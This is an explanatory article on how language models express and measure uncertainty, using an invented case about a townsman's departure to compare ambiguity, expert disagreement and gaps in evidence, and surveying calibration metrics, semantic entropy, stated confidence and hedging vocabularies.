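# How Language Models Communicate Uncertainty, Ambiguity, Disagreement and the Limits of Evidence

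## Four reasons an answer can be uncertain

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A model communicates uncertainty when its answer contains something that lets the reader judge how far to rely on it, such as a percentage, a "probably", a question back to the user or a refusal to choose. Often the answer contains no such signal. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave several chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the date, headline and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged with phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

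Models have improved a good deal since then. But the test was simple in one respect, because every article had one date and one publisher, so a chatbot's answers could be marked right or wrong. Many questions can't be checked so easily. A question may have two readings, experts may disagree about it, or the document that would settle it may have burned three centuries ago. A model can give the same fluent answer in all of these cases, though each calls for a different one.

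### How a model comes to sound sure

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

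Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, warn against reading this product as the chance that the answer is true, because it also depends on the answer's length and wording. For example, a model gives different probabilities to "He left in 1664" and "It was in 1664 that he went away", even though they make the same claim.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages and code. At this stage the model only continues text, so it may treat an instruction as the opening of a document, as a comparison in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. In post-training, developers train it to respond like an assistant, using sample dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. Often they then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank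 alternative answers, developers train a second program to predict those rankings, and they adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. According to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), nobody checks the model's internal states during this process. Raters judge the answer they read, and nothing in the procedure directly ties its confident tone to the model's probabilities.

### When and why did John Webb leave the town?

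Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "When and why did John Webb leave the town?" The only surviving source from the period is a register in which the town clerk recorded arrivals and departures. Two modern historians have written about it.

Suppose first that the clerk entered Webb's departure under 1664 and that the model swaps two digits and produces 1646. This is ignorance, because anyone can find the settled answer in the register, but the model lacks it. If the model's probabilities give some sign that the year is uncertain, a good answer includes that uncertainty: "I think it was 1646, but I am only about 70% sure of the year. The town register would settle it." The year is still wrong, but the reader knows to doubt it and where to check.

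Now suppose the register lists two men of that name, a cooper who left in 1664 and a schoolmaster who left in 1681. The question is ambiguous because it has two reasonable readings with different answers. Being certain of both dates would not settle which man the user means. A good answer is "Two John Webbs left, the cooper in 1664 and the schoolmaster in 1681. Which one do you mean?"

An answer can also be uncertain because experts disagree, as two historians do about why the cooper left. One thinks he left because of debt, since several other craftsmen left in the same bad years. The other thinks he left because of his religion, since three families whom the clerk marked as Quakers left in the same year. Both understand the question in the same way and know the register. A good answer attributes each view and gives its grounds, so that the user can weigh them.

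An answer can also be uncertain because of the limits of evidence. The clerk wrote down Webb's name, his trade and the year but no reason, and no letter, court paper or diary mentions Webb. The sources are consistent with debt, religion and several explanations neither historian has proposed, such as a legacy or a quarrel with a neighbour. A good answer separates what is attested (stated in a source) from what is inferred (concluded from sources that do not state it): "The clerk recorded that Webb left in 1664. He recorded no reason, and no other surviving source mentions one. Debt and religion are both inferences."

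Disagreement and the limits of evidence often occur together, as they do here, but either can occur alone. Historians may all agree that nobody can tell why Webb left. And if his debts had come from fines for missing church, two historians with every relevant document could still disagree about whether to call the debts or the fines the reason he left.

"I am 70% sure" fits only the misremembered year, because one can look up a hundred answers that the model gave at 70% and check whether about seventy are right. With two Webbs, the reader cannot tell whether the figure is the chance that the date is correct or the chance that the user means the cooper. In the historians' dispute, it replaces two arguments with a number. For Webb's motive, it could mislead the reader. Believers in subjective probability are right that one can hold a degree of belief about anything, including a motive. But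 if 70% were a reasonable bet only because seven in ten coopers who left such towns were in debt, the reader would take a fact about coopers for evidence about Webb.

Experiments show the problem with using a single number for uncertainty. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Nakov, Panov and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one without the detail needed to tell what it was about. They tried 16 ways of scoring confidence on five models and measured how well each score ranked good answers above bad ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All 16 did best when every question had a single right answer. For confidence that the models put into words, the average was 0.61 on those questions, 0.26 on questions with several acceptable answers, and 0.42 on a mixture of single-answer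 and underspecified questions. Having several acceptable answers raised the measured uncertainty, while ambiguity lowered it, so a vague question could look like an easy one. Asking models to name the reason for their doubt did not reliably solve the problem in 2025. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that they tended to call the question ambiguous and seldom admitted a lack of ability.

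### A model that recalls everything

How much of the uncertainty about John Webb would go away if a model perfectly recalled every surviving text, including the register, both historians' books and any papers left in attics?

The swapped digits would. The model would produce 1664 every time, because the clerk wrote 1664. (Recall is not reasoning, so mistakes of arithmetic or logic could survive, but not mistakes about what is in a text.)

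A model with perfect recall would know that there were two Webbs, but not which one the user had in mind. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that even a language model trained on enough data to answer any task correctly would face unclear questions, because the missing information lies with the user. Perfect recall wouldn't settle the historians' disagreement either, even though the model would have memorized both their books.

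Perfect recall would still not reveal the motive, but it would establish that no surviving text contains one. When an ordinary model gives no motive, it may have missed a document or the record may have a gap, and the reader can't tell which. The year is also a little less certain than it seemed, because the clerk may have made the entry late or got it wrong, and a model with perfect recall would repeat his error. Better memory, which is much of what larger models and larger training sets provide, therefore removes one of the four reasons for uncertainty and leaves the other three.

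### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric, which literally mean "relating to knowledge" and "relating to chance" (Bickford Smith and colleagues, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted and remains however much data is collected. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin, for which no further information will get a forecaster past 50% accuracy.

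The uncertainty behind Webb's misremembered year is plainly epistemic. Ambiguity is harder to classify. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it aleatoric because even a "perfect model" could not resolve it. Yet the user can resolve it by saying "I mean the cooper", and no chance is involved. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that this kind of uncertainty is strictly neither aleatoric nor epistemic. Disagreement is also hard to classify. When several people label the same item differently, researchers commonly treat the spread as aleatoric noise. That may be fair when the annotators are tired, but it is a poor description of two historians who have reasons for their different views.

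The missing motive is the most instructive case that doesn't fit. Webb presumably knew why he left, so the uncertainty isn't random. It should therefore be epistemic, and more data should reduce it. But a thousand more pages of the same register would not reduce it, because they would give names, trades and years but no reasons.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this is a gap in the classification. Suppose a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and observations can come from two places. All the training data comes from the first, where every observation is a fair coin toss unrelated to J. At the second, every observation equals J, and the task is to predict one of these. The uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however much training data one collects, although a single observation from the second place would remove it. The usual mathematical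 measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, since anyone who knew J would have none. But by the usual definition, epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data, and this uncertainty never does, so the measure and the definition cannot both be right.

Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a different kind of source can remove. In the archive, all the data is in the register, so a letter from Webb to his brother would be a different kind of source. Uncertainty about Webb's motive is therefore of the second kind, provided that such a letter exists. If it does not, the uncertainty is removable only in principle.

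In an older and more pragmatic view, the label depends on the investigator. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possible way to reduce it and aleatory otherwise. By that rule, the uncertainty about Webb's motive would change from aleatory to epistemic if an archivist found an unopened box of family letters, although nothing about 1664 had changed. The rule is useful for planning research but less useful to a reader who wants to know what is wrong with an answer. Despite their criticism, Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms for work on training, particularly for deciding which data to collect next.

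Among finer classifications, the closest to the four reasons here is Braun and colleagues' division into ambiguity, conflicting evidence, incompleteness and general uncertainty. They also found preliminary signs that models represent these differently internally. They compared a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differed only in the kind of doubt they induced, then translated the differences back into vocabulary. The difference for ambiguity translated to words such as "ambiguous", conflicting evidence to "controversial", and incompleteness to "cannot" and "unable". However, their incompleteness category doesn't separate missing knowledge, as when a model has forgotten the register, from missing information, as when the clerk never wrote the reason down. For historical questions, this is the most important distinction.

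### Calibration, and how to score it

When a question has a settled answer, percentages are useful and researchers can test them. The basic test is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues explain that if a model gives answers with 45% confidence, about 45 in 100 should be right. This confidence can be stated confidence, which the model expresses to the reader, or model confidence, which researchers infer from its probabilities or behaviour.

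In another invented case, a model gives the year each of ten townspeople left and states its confidence in each answer. Someone then checks the years against the register.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| 5 | 90% | no | 0.81 |
| 6 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| 7 | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
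| 8 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 9 | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| 10 | 30% | no | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. The model got four of its five answers at 90% confidence right, a gap of 0.10. It got two of four right at 70%, a gap of 0.20, and its one answer at 30% was wrong, a gap of 0.30. The expected calibration error is therefore (0.5 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.20) + (0.1 × 0.30) = 0.16, where 0 would be perfect. Ten answers are far too few for a serious estimate. For example, the single answer at 30% would have produced a gap of at least 0.30 whether it was right or wrong.

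The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Here the score is 2.10 ÷ 10 = 0.21, and lower is better. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, invented the score. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) works through ten forecasts of rain that scored 0.19. He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs to 2 and his figures are double those in current use. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything but their real estimate. A score with this property is now called a proper scoring rule.

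Calibration error can improve while the Brier score gets worse. Suppose the model had attached 60% to all ten answers. Six of the ten were right, so its calibration error would be zero, better than 0.16, but its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than 0.21. The uniform 60% matches the model's overall accuracy but doesn't help the reader decide which years to check.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, found the same weakness in the usual tests of calibration, which hold the evidence for each question fixed. A model could appear perfectly calibrated on these tests by reporting its average success rate on each question as its confidence, whatever evidence it had. They gave models different parts of the file for the same medical case, measured how often the answers were right with each version, and trained the models' confidence to match those rates. On emergency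 admissions, this cut Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105.

All these figures depend on the column headed "Right?". Li and colleagues fill it in by comparing each answer with a gold answer, the one the dataset lists as correct. The register can supply the gold answer for the year the cooper left. With two John Webbs, the grader must first decide which one the user meant. In the historians' dispute, the grader has to take a side. No one can mark an answer about the clerk's motive right or wrong, because the clerk never wrote it down.

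## What a model's confidence measures

A calibration test needs a confidence for every answer, and researchers have four main ways to get one. They can read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree, train a second program to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This last number is stated confidence, but researchers often use it in place of model confidence. The four methods can give quite different figures for the same answer.

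### Access and cost

Token probabilities need the least extra computation of any measure of confidence, because the model computes them anyway. Their product shrinks with every extra token, so researchers usually take the geometric mean instead, p(y | x)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. Many companies do not let outsiders see these probabilities.

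The measured confidence also depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept five open models' answers fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.15 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.73 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too, and the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%. Researchers call this chance AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the ranking, so a measure can have a good AUROC even if all its percentages are far too high.

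The software picks tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. One way to measure its confidence is to ask the question several times and count how many answers agree. This needs only the answers, so it works with any chatbot, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

The third method uses activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. Researchers record activations for answers already marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Outsiders can see activations only in open models, so *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes on five open models but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on stated confidence alone.

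The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for a number. In 2022, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* had GPT-3 attach figures such as 61% to its answers to arithmetic questions. Newer prompts ask for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including one for "none of the above". But the model generates "61%" token by token, like any other text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) warns that such a figure may reflect a learned style of communication. A hybrid method, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to the token "True".

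| Measure | What it needs | Cost beyond one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's output probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement | Only the text of the answers | One more answer per sample, plus comparing them |
| Probe | Activations, and answers already marked right or wrong | Training once, then almost none |
| Number on request | Only the text of the answer | A few tokens |

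### Semantic entropy

Agreement between answers is easy to count on a multiple-choice test, but harder when the same answer can be worded differently, as in "He came in 1641" and "Webb's arrival dates from 1641". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

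Suppose a user asks when John Webb the cooper arrived in the town. The first step is to sample ten answers from the model. Their wording varies, but six give 1641, three give 1642 and one gives 1640.

A second language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. That leaves three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The last step is to compute the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how spread out they are:

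SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The model's 0.90 falls between the values for an even split across two answers (0.69) and across three (1.10). This version only counts the answers in each group, so it works without token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights the groups using token probabilities, and the two versions performed about equally well.

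Grouping takes judgement. If two of the six answers had said "the spring of 1641", they would imply 1641, but 1641 would not imply spring. So the two answers would form a fourth group and raise the entropy to 1.28, although they don't contradict the other four. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

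Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than any particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the user receives 1641 or 1640. Someone who wants a measure of confidence in 1641 can instead use its share of the samples, 60%.

The method aims to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, most of them from 2023, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled answers to those questions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduced the computation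 needed by training a probe to predict the entropy from a single answer.

### A comparison of 80 models

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. A single prompt asked each model for a short analysis, an answer (hedged if the model was uncertain) and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers could then measure confidence in the same response from its token probabilities, the stated number and the hedges. To score the hedges, they removed the number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the remaining text sounded. On average, they dropped 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence.

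The hedges did best on average, with calibration error about 10% lower and AUROC about 10% higher than the next-best method. But the results for individual models are much less consistent.

| Model | Error: tokens | Error: number | Error: hedges | AUROC: tokens | AUROC: number | AUROC: hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.579 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
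| Grok 3 (beta) | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | not available | 0.055 | 0.094 | not available | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.762 |

The hedges' lead is largest in tiny models such as Qwen3-0.6B, but part of that lead doesn't come from the models expressing doubt. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to score such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. In several strong models, the plain number did at least as well as the hedges. For GPT-4.1, token probabilities had by far the lowest calibration error but ranked the answers worst.

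The result for token probabilities may also be partly due to averaging them over the whole response, including the wording of the analysis. When Kim and Kang compared token probabilities with stated numbers, which method did better depended on the prompt in which they read the probabilities in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Tao and colleagues left agreement out of their main comparison because of the computation it requires, but they tested it on the Qwen3 family with ten extra samples per question. For the 32-billion-parameter model, its calibration error was 0.082, compared with 0.149 for token probabilities and more than 0.2 for the other two methods. Its AUROC was 0.817, and none of the others exceeded 0.705. Agreement may well be the best choice for a reasonably capable model when the extra computation is practical. However, Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only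 a model's text and found none that was best everywhere, although combinations of several signals usually did well.

The most worrying result for historical questions is that confidence was a poorer guide in subjects where answers depend more on knowledge than on calculation. AUROC was over 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

### Frontier models in 2026

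Those 80 models are now old. Most of the 2026 results on leading models concern stated numbers, since companies often withhold everything else.

On some tasks, models' confidence estimates have become good. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points, but that a few weeks later, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1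 points of its accuracy.

That result doesn't carry over to harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Choosing problems that a model rates highly tends to select those it overestimates, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points. The ranking was still useful, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70.

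The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84% of the time. To interpret a stated confidence of 98%, a user therefore needs to know how often that model has been right on similar questions.

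### "The model answers consistently, so it knows"

Consistent answers across samples show that a model knows something only if its errors vary from sample to sample. The texts it learned from also have to be roughly independent, so that an answer they agree on is probably true. Inferring knowledge from consistency is still partly reasonable. Agreement between samples has given good results, and someone who is guessing a date will probably guess differently the next time, whereas someone who knows it will repeat it.

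Many errors vary from sample to sample, but some do not. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46, slightly below chance, for those that did not. Semantic entropy measures variation, so it was bound to fail on errors selected for having none, but the other measures also got worse. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for token probabilities, from 0.76 to 0.63 for P(True) and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent errors. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may therefore be the kind that measures of agreement miss.

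Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes this worse in one way and better in another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can work with or without reasoning. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, it went from 38% to 51%. Yet reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which the models got fewer than half of their samples right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement therefore remains some evidence that an answer is right. How much varies, and it can be alarmingly little: Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. (Students submitted those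 runs without logging the model version, so the figure is rough.)

Whether the training texts are independent matters even more for history. Suppose ten witnesses, each right seven times out of ten, all choose 1641 over 1642. If they are independent and the two years were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of 1641 are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine copied the tenth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

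Copying of this kind happens in scientific literature. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in a number of research papers, although no such technique exists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* gives a likely origin, suggested by the software engineer Alexander Magazinov. A program that digitized a two-column article from 1959 may have read straight across the page, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, researchers at Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase to language models' training data, and it also turned up in text from Claude 3.5. Scientists who write with such models can then put it into new papers. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that filtering out the phrase would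 also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

If Magazinov is right, those papers all go back to one misread page, so they aren't independent evidence for the technique. The case shows that frequency in the training texts can come from copying, though not that a model would repeat the phrase in ten samples out of ten. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in those texts as one possible cause of consistent errors. The same thing could happen with Webb if a Victorian historian misread 1647 as 1641 in the town register, forty later books repeated the date, and nobody put the register itself online. A model could then give 1641 every time, with a semantic entropy of zero.

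Asking a second model helps somewhat. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one, and Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding a second model's activations. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, especially when both were generally accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure. Still, if both models learned about Webb's arrival from the same forty books, their agreement adds little evidence.

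### Confidence and the evidence in the world

The questions so far have had right answers, but the question of why Webb left may not, which is a more basic problem than consistent errors.

Imagine two versions of the town. In one, the archive holds an unread letter in which Webb tells his brother that he is leaving because of his debts. In the other, nobody ever wrote such a letter. Everything in print is the same in both, including a book that gives debt as the reason. Training a model in the same way on those texts will produce the same model in both towns. It will have the same token probabilities, spread of samples and activations, and it will give the same number when asked how confident it is. No measure computed from the model alone can therefore show whether the surviving evidence includes Webb's own explanation.

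*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) makes the mathematical point that semantic entropy depends only on the model's distribution of outputs. Suppose five of ten samples give debt as Webb's reason and five give religion. The entropy is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whether the model has a poor memory of a settled answer, two historians disagree, or the clerk recorded no reason. Nobody can train a probe on answers about Webb's motive either, because nobody can mark them as right or wrong.

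The "unknowable" questions in *ConfidenceBench* show the same limit for stated numbers. One question asks for the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model with no information about the kiosk can sensibly state 25% for one of four options, and the better models tended to do so. (They were right more often than that, so they were underconfident.) But ffrench-Constant and colleagues had checked the colour, so evidence existed that the models lacked. An answer of 25% would have been just as sensible if nobody had recorded the colour.

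A model may have read about the state of the evidence. If a historian has written that no source explains Webb's departure, a model can repeat that, perhaps with high confidence. The useful information is then the statement about the sources. The model's confidence in that statement is open to the same objections, including that the historian may have been wrong and everyone else copied the mistake.

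Giving a model documents helps only if it finds and uses the right ones. Sánchez asked six leading models questions about a collection of financial documents, sometimes giving them only the relevant files and sometimes the whole collection. The evidence was sufficient in both cases, but accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower with the whole collection. Sánchez also found that confidence did not reliably identify the wrong answers, so he argues that people who must sign off on an answer should ask for "receipts" that trace each claim to its supporting document. The receipt for Webb's departure in 1664 would be the clerk's entry in the register, but the receipt for debt as the reason could only be a historian's inference.

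## Putting degrees of confidence into words

Suppose a user asks when Webb the cooper arrived, and a model answers 1641 in six of ten samples. Suppose also that 60% is a fair estimate of the chance that this year is right. The user sees a sentence rather than that percentage. "Webb arrived in 1641" hides the doubt, and "Webb probably arrived in 1641" conveys it only if the user takes "probably" to mean something near 60%. People had the same problem communicating with one another long before language models existed.

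### Kent's odds and the IPCC's scale

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recalls a US intelligence estimate that he and his colleagues issued in March 1951, which called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and found that the odds they had meant ranged from 20% to 80%.

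He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence justified. They then started from the numbers instead and used five grades. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" covered 40% to 60%, "probably not" 20% to 40%, and "almost certainly not" 2% to 12%.

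Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would take only a general impression from a sentence, however carefully it was worded. Kent admitted that this was true and deplored it. He gave up on an official vocabulary. However, a CIA survey reported in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions, which suggests that the need was real.

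The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, did adopt an official scale. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define its seven main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
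| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a finding with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", expresses confidence in a finding, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Confidence can differ even when the probability is the same. For example, two forecasters may both put the chance of a wet summer at 70%, one after decades of measurements and the other on a hunch.

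The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understands the IPCC's terms. In an experiment published in 2009, volunteers read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each term was meant to convey. Volunteers who saw only the words gave figures closer to 50% than the scale prescribes, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended and "very unlikely" a higher one. Those who saw the numerical range next to the word came closer to the official meaning and agreed more with one another. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries.

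The meaning of words like "possible" also depends on context. In the human studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%. People took it to mean a higher probability when the consequences were worse. For example, they thought deafness more likely than insomnia when both were "possible", even though the conditions were equally common.

### Faithful but wrong

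A hedge can match how often the model is right, which makes it calibrated, or match the model's own confidence, which makes it faithful. The two come apart easily. Imagine four models that each give 100 arrival dates from the town register, always with the same stated confidence:

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Samples agree 60% of the time, the model states 60%, and 60 dates are right | Samples agree 95% of the time, the model states 95%, and 40 dates are right |
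| Unfaithful | Samples agree 95% of the time, the model states 60%, and 60 dates are right | Samples agree 60% of the time, the model states 95%, and 60 dates are right |

The faithful but miscalibrated model could have learned its dates from a Victorian historian's misreadings, which many later sources copied. It reports its confidence accurately, but its dates are usually wrong. Developers might have produced the unfaithful but calibrated model by checking its earlier dates, finding that 60% were right, and training it to state 60% confidence. That model is more useful to a reader, even though its wording misrepresents its samples.

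Faithfulness has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it without knowing the right answers. They could test it even on the question of Webb's motive, but a high score would mean only that the wording matched the model's samples.

### The faithfulness score and cMFG

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure faithfulness by splitting an answer into separate claims. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. To estimate confidence in the claim, the researchers sample 20 more answers to the same question. A sample counts as 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither, and the average is the model's confidence. For an answer with N claims, the score is:

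F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The answer "John Webb was a cooper who arrived in 1641" makes two claims without hedging, so each has a decisiveness of 1. All 20 extra samples say Webb was a cooper, so confidence in that claim is 1. Twelve give 1641, six give another year and two give no year, so confidence in the date is (12 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.65. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.35, and the score is 1 − 0.35 ÷ 2 = 0.825. If the model instead writes "who probably arrived in 1641" and Gemini rates that claim's decisiveness at 0.7, the score rises to 0.975.

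The true date doesn't affect either score, so both would be the same if Webb had really arrived in 1647. Padding an answer with easy claims also raises its score. The flat claim about the date would score only 0.65 by itself, but adding the easy claim about Webb's trade raised the answer's score to 0.825.

A model that is usually confident could get a high average score by never hedging. Liu and colleagues therefore report conditional mean faithfulness generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten bins by the model's confidence, averages the scores in each bin, and averages the bin results with equal weight. Suppose a model that never hedges gives 90 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 10 with a confidence of 0.35. Its ordinary average is 0.89, but its cMFG is (0.95 + 0.35) ÷ 2 = 0.65.

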